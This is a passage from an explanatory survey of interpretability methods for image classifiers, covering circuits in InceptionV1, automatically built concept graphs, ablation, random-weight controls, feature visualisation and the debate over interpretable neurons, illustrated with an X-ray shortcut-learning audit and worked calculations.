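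An explanation of one accurate bottleneck model doesn't show which concepts the task requires or which ones another model uses. An auditor has to confirm that the explanation comes from the exact model in use, and repeat the audit after retraining even if accuracy hasn't changed.

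## How do the guarantees of mechanistic methods compare?

Most of the methods so far start with a concept and look for its effect on the output, whereas mechanistic methods start with the network's parts and explain what they compute together. For DeGrave and colleagues' X-ray network, a mechanistic account might describe a group of neurons that respond to the laterality marker, the weights that carry their activations to a later neuron, and that neuron's effect on the COVID-19 logit. Researchers don't have to list "marker" as a concept beforehand, but they need evidence for each step of the account and for the names they give to the parts.

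### A circuit that detects curves

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues developed this approach in *Zoom In* (2020) on InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They call the basic unit a feature, which is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Each neuron adds up weighted activations from the layer before and outputs zero if the total is negative. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons respond to can therefore work out from the weights what the later one computes.

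One early layer of InceptionV1 has ten neurons that respond to curves, each tuned to a different orientation. They get their input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors. Each simpler detector connects to a curve neuron through a five-by-five grid of weights. The positive weights trace the shape of the curve if the two are tuned to similar orientations, while the weights along the curve are negative if the orientations are opposite.

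In an invented example, the curve passes through five positions in the grid, each with a weight of 1, and the neuron subtracts 2 from its total. A matching curve in the image activates the simpler detector at 0.8 in all five positions, so the neuron outputs 5 × 0.8 − 2 = 2. A straight line runs along the curve at only two of the positions, so the total is 2 × 0.8 − 2 = −0.4, and the neuron outputs zero because the total is negative. A curve that bends the other way activates detectors that have negative weights, which lowers the total further.

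*Curve Detectors*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, examines one of the ten neurons in detail. Without seeing the neuron's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand according to whether they contained a suitable curve. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. To decide how much the weak cases matter, the researchers multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output.

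The researchers attribute the rest to noisy images and labelling errors. That is plausible, because when they traced the activation back, they found faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images. Still, their account of almost half the output of a very well studied neuron depends on interpretation.

Many of the images that activate the neuron most strongly show clocks, so someone who named it from those images could easily have called it "clock". Artificial drawings helped rule out that label, since a simple drawn curve could raise the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

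In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested their account by building the circuit themselves, setting the weights of an artificial network by hand. Its neurons responded much like InceptionV1's to curves of many sizes and orientations. A mistaken account of the algorithm would be unlikely to pass this test. The result shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves roughly the way InceptionV1 does, but InceptionV1 could also be doing something else. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

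Later layers are harder to describe. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons. Since cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them. But an auditor who ablated a "dog" neuron might also impair the recognition of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five things, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships.

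### A graph of concepts across layers

Nobody could study every neuron of a large network in this much detail. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) instead builds a graph automatically, with concepts as nodes and their influence on one another as edges. Its main example is ResNet50.

At each position in a layer, the network has a list of activations. The method collects 50,000 such lists per layer, favouring positions that contribute more to the output. It groups similar lists and uses the average of each group as a concept's direction. Each layer has eight times as many concepts as activations per position. The method approximates any new list of activations as a weighted sum of a few concepts, and labels each concept with the image regions that produced it.

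The approximation loses a good deal. The researchers measure the loss by the relative error:

relative error = ‖a − â‖ ÷ ‖a‖

Here a is the original list and â is the approximation. If (3, 4) becomes (3, 2), the error is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The errors across eight layers of ResNet50 were as follows:

| Source of the concepts | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar activations | 0.37 | 0.69 |
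| Sparse autoencoder | 0.48 | 1.90 |

Replacing every activation with zero would give an error of 1, and the autoencoders did worse than that in six of the eight layers. This is probably weak evidence about autoencoders in general, because the researchers estimated the autoencoders' concept strengths in a single step but optimised the strengths for the grouped activations separately for each input. Choi and colleagues found that such optimisation makes a large difference. In the last two layers, the autoencoders were slightly more accurate than the groups.

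To find the edges, the researchers pass the approximate activations from an earlier layer to a later one and measure how closely the result points in the direction of a later concept. They divide the credit among the earlier concepts using Integrated Gradients, which scales all the earlier concepts up from zero together, averages each one's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the concept's strength.

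For a simplified example, suppose the strength of "striped cat face" is

max(0, 3 × stripes + ears − 2)

and "stripes" and "ears" both have a strength of 1, so the result is 2. As the two are scaled up, nothing happens until the halfway point. The average gradients are therefore half of 3 and half of 1, and the credit is 1.5 for stripes and 0.5 for ears. Ablation gives different numbers. Removing the stripes lowers the result from 2 to 0, and removing the ears lowers it to 1, so the effects are 2 and 1. An edge with a value of 0.5 doesn't mean that removing the earlier concept would lower the later one by 0.5.

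Kim, Han and Kwak checked the edges on 100 ImageNet photographs. They deleted the earlier concepts one at a time, starting with those that had received the most credit, and measured how well the later layer still matched the target concept. They also added the concepts back in the same order. Of the methods they compared, Integrated Gradients produced the steepest fall in the match during deletion and the steepest rise during addition, so it was the best at identifying influential concepts.

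This test has two limits for an audit. It measures the match with a later concept, so it doesn't show how a deletion affects the predicted class. The researchers also made the deletions in approximate activations, and in some layers the part left out of the approximation was more than half as long as the original activation vector. The test supports the graph as a description of the approximated network, but the real network may also use what the approximation left out.

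In one case, ResNet50 classified a tiger cat as a boxer dog. The graph showed one route from the lower part of the image, through striped legs and faces, to "tiger cat", and a competing route from the upper part to "boxer". The researchers present this as a diagnosis, but they assessed the example by eye. An auditor could test it by deleting the concepts on the boxer route from the network's real activations and checking whether the prediction changes to "tiger cat". Kim, Han and Kwak say their method generates plausible explanations and don't claim that it formally identifies causes.

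### What an ablation establishes

Ablation and overwriting provide more direct evidence than an edge in such a graph. If an auditor changes one neuron's activation and the COVID-19 logit for an X-ray falls by 2, the change caused that drop, whatever the neuron represents.

The size of the effect depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for every image, and the logit is twice the activation minus 8. The logit is then 2. Setting the activation to zero lowers the logit to −8, which looks like a large effect, although the neuron carries no information about which image was shown. Replacing the activation with its average changes nothing. To test whether a neuron passes on information about the marker, an auditor can replace its activation with the one it has for the same X-ray without the marker. Huang and Chang's transplants between images followed the same logic.

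Ablation also doesn't show that a neuron's label is correct. Suppose an auditor has labelled a neuron "laterality marker", but it actually responds to any bright patch near a corner. Ablating it lowers the logit by the same amount whichever description is right. To check the label, the auditor has to change the image, for example by dimming the marker or adding a bright patch without a letter.

A result of zero is the easiest to misread. Suppose two neurons both detect the marker and a later neuron takes the larger of their activations, each of which is 3. Ablating either one leaves the later neuron at 3, while ablating both lowers it to 0. As with the concepts in the ship photograph, testing them one at a time would miss both. Testing every pair in a layer of 512 neurons would take 130,816 tests, and even those would miss the effect if there is a third copy.

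Real networks have spare routes of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes earlier work in which ablating one part changed little because other parts compensated. Dreyer and colleagues' melanoma classifier may be another example, since it remained sensitive to plasters and rulers after they removed 40 neurons linked to such artefacts.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

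Redundancy also causes problems for methods that search for circuits, many of which look for a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. If the X-ray network can use either the lungs or the marker, such a search may correctly identify the lung circuit as sufficient but miss the marker circuit.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce the same result. It distinguishes overdetermination from underspecification, where several explanations describe different computations but fit the available measurements equally well. Underspecification mainly affects probes and autoencoders, and stricter limits on what counts as an explanation can reduce it. Overdetermination mainly affects ablation and circuit searches. To deal with it, an auditor has to run more targeted experiments, such as blocking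 the lung circuit to see what remains.

A circuit can also perform differently from the network it came from. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extracts a circuit for each image category by removing connections, then scores how well the circuit can replace the original output. The typical circuit reached 85% of the full network's score with 5.0% of the connections, and 188% of that score with about 13.3%.

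A circuit that outperforms the full network can't fully explain the network's behavior. The researchers suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes the interference. An auditor would need to know about that interference because it may explain why the full network misclassifies some images. Some pairs of categories shared less than 1% of their circuitry and others more than 99%, so removing a shortcut from one category's circuit could affect many other categories or almost none.

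### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many methods for studying neural networks produce plausible explanations even of networks that have learned nothing. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that appeared to respond to human emotions, because they had run a great many tests without correcting for false positives.

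The paper demonstrates this by feeding 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained version of the language model BERT, whose weights were random. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, though a correction for the number of tests would probably remove these correlations. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still recover some of what the words conveyed.

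Image methods have the same weakness. The paper cites work in which saliency maps still looked plausible after researchers randomised the network's weights. It also cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, including in random networks. Experiments on a network's internals therefore don't automatically prevent the problem, because if a search can choose among enough candidate circuits, some will fit by accident.

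The obvious control is to repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Suppose a probe detects the laterality marker with 90% accuracy in the trained X-ray network and 86% in a random one. The auditor can still conclude that the activations contain the marker, but only four percentage points of that accuracy could be due to training. When researchers formalised this comparison for probes, it eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Auditors can also randomise only some layers to answer narrower questions, such as where in the network the information becomes easier to read.

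The same control would be useful for a concept graph. If a random ResNet50 produced graphs with equally steep deletion curves, those curves would be poor evidence that a concept graph had captured something the network learned. The test is fairly weak, as the paper acknowledges, because two incompatible circuits can both fit a trained network much better than they fit a random one.

### Saying what a visual feature represents

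Researchers may establish that a feature matters without being able to say what it is. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that identifying features is harder for images than for text, because text comes in separate words, while an image has no ready-made units.

The usual way to interpret a feature is to look at photographs that activate it above some cut-off. Very strong activations are rare, so most of these photographs may be only just above the cut-off. A small change in the cut-off then replaces many of the examples and can make the feature seem to mean something else. The main alternative is to generate an image that activates the feature as strongly as possible, as Olah and colleagues did. Such an image can look so unlike a photograph that people struggle to interpret it.

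Zhou and colleagues give each possible image a weight that combines how natural it is with how strongly it activates the feature:

weight = p × e^(βs)

Here p is the image's probability among natural images, s is the feature's activation and β controls how much the activation counts. If β is 1, three equally natural images with activations of 1, 2 and 3 have weights in the ratio 2.7 : 7.4 : 20.1. Strong examples get most of the weight, without a sudden cut-off. In a test on artificial data with an average activation of 6, slightly raising the target level shifted 3.2% of the probability with a cut-off and 1.5% with these weights.

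In practice, an image generator produces examples that follow the weights, a method tested on DINOv3, a large vision network. These examples should be more representative, but a person still has to decide what they have in common, and any biases in the generator could affect that judgement.

In vision transformers, the location where a feature is active can be misleading, because each patch's activations soon mix in information from the rest of the image. Kim, Han and Kwak named one autoencoder feature in a version of CLIP "Despair". In one photograph it was most active over irrelevant background, but tracing the activation back led to spilled pills. For another feature, the traced regions showed three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in a second, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. "Three" is a reasonable name for that feature, but "Despair" is more doubtful, since a feature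 that responded only to scattered pills would fit the same photograph.

### Are single neurons interpretable?

Many researchers turned from neurons to autoencoders because of examples such as a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues generated images to activate this neuron and got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They rejected the idea that it responds to something cats and cars share.

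In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers behind that work, changed his mind. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. The two accounts make different predictions. If Cammarata is right, a drawing of a V without fur or metal should activate the neuron, much as drawn curves activated the curve detectors.

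He also blames the network's design. In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After he adopted later design changes meant to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% were, with no change in model size or training data. This is the most relevant result for image classifiers, but it applies to a redesigned network, and an auditor may have to examine an older one as it is. Dreyer and colleagues' trouble with VGG-16's polysemantic neurons fits the idea that design matters.

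Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models.

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which have little in common, but it promotes the word "John" for both. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses partly by switching neurons off, and found that making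 a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Other work on language models has reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons can be described briefly and that their behaviour is predictable.

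Even if a person understood every neuron, a single prediction may still depend on too many of them to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

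It isn't clear how far these results carry over to images. Most language models are transformers, but many image classifiers are not, and Barez and colleagues list the transfer of mechanistic methods beyond transformers as an open problem. There is also older evidence that neurons miss some visual features, since InceptionV1 has no curve-detecting neuron for certain orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors, which filled some of these gaps. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. Both sides could be partly right, because a network can have mostly understandable neurons and still store some features across several of them.

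It is probably best to examine both individual neurons and the directions an autoencoder learns in an audit. Individual neurons don't change when someone trains another autoencoder, so two auditors can at least examine the same ones. But the network could still be using the laterality marker even if no neuron or learned direction seems to represent it.

### The methods side by side

The table compares what each approach claims and what that claim rests on.

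| Approach | Claim | Ground | Main assumption | Features nobody listed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Everything that affects the class passes through the concept scores | The model's design | Each score carries only the concept in its name | Can leak through the scores | A new model, with labels from people or another model |
| TCAV | A small step along a concept's direction usually raises the logit | Gradients and a significance test | The direction represents the concept | Remain untested | A few dozen pictures per concept |
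| Discovered concepts | Certain patterns recur in the activations | How well the patterns rebuild the activations | The names fit the patterns | Can appear, if the dictionary includes them | Training a dictionary and checking up to thousands of names |
| Formal concept explanations | A set of concepts is enough to keep or change a prediction | Logical proof and runs of the network | Erasure works, and restoring a concept never undoes the prediction | Usually stay in the activations | Many runs of the network |
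| Circuits | Certain parts produce a behaviour in a particular way | Weights, ablation and overwriting | No other route matters, and the names fit the parts | Can appear without a name | Highest when people do the work by hand |

The entries for bottlenecks describe a strict bottleneck without a side channel, and formal explanations vary in what they assume. The methods in the last row differ widely in how much human effort they take. Olah and colleagues drew on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. Software can prune a network or build a concept graph with much less human work, but this gives weaker evidence for what each part does.

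The approaches that can reveal unlisted features produce less certain findings. A circuit might show that a bottleneck's "streaked breast" score is really tracking grass, but the evidence for the circuit covers only the parts and images tested. All five approaches also depend on a person or another model to match numbers to names, and none of the grounds in the third column guarantees that the names are right.

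### Ablating a concept's direction

Concept-based and mechanistic methods meet when an auditor finds a direction for a named concept and then ablates it. Canizales and colleagues do this when they erase concepts to build their explanations, and Vitry and colleagues do it to repair a classifier. The calculation subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the concept's direction:

new activations = a − (a · v)v

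Here a is the list of activations and v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose the activations are (4, 1), the direction for "laterality marker" is (0.6, 0.8), and the last layer gives the two activations weights of 1 and 0.5. The logit is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. Since a · v is 3.2, subtracting 3.2v from a gives new activations of (2.08, −1.56), and the logit falls to 1.3.

The drop of 3.2 is the product of two factors, how strongly the direction is present (3.2) and how steeply the logit rises along it (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1). TCAV uses only whether the second factor is positive. For an image with activations (4, −3), the first factor is 0, so ablating the direction changes nothing, but TCAV would still count the image toward the marker's score. Ablation therefore measures how much of the current prediction depends on the direction, which TCAV does not.

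The multiplication is exact only when the rest of the network is linear, as it is after the second-to-last layer of DeGrave and colleagues' network. In earlier layers, an auditor has to run the network again to measure the effect. Ablation can also create activations that the network never produces. Many layers set negative values to zero, for example, so they could not output the −1.56 above. A useful control is to ablate random directions that are equally strong in the image. If they lower the logit just as much, the effect has little to do with the marker.

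An ablation result is only as reliable as the direction ablated, which may, for example, mix the marker with the shoulder beside it. Editing the image provides a check. Suppose an auditor ablated the marker's direction in the negative X-ray that DeGrave and colleagues had edited, and this undid only 4 of the 13.85 points that the swapped marker had added to the log odds. Most of the marker's effect on the output would then not pass through that direction.
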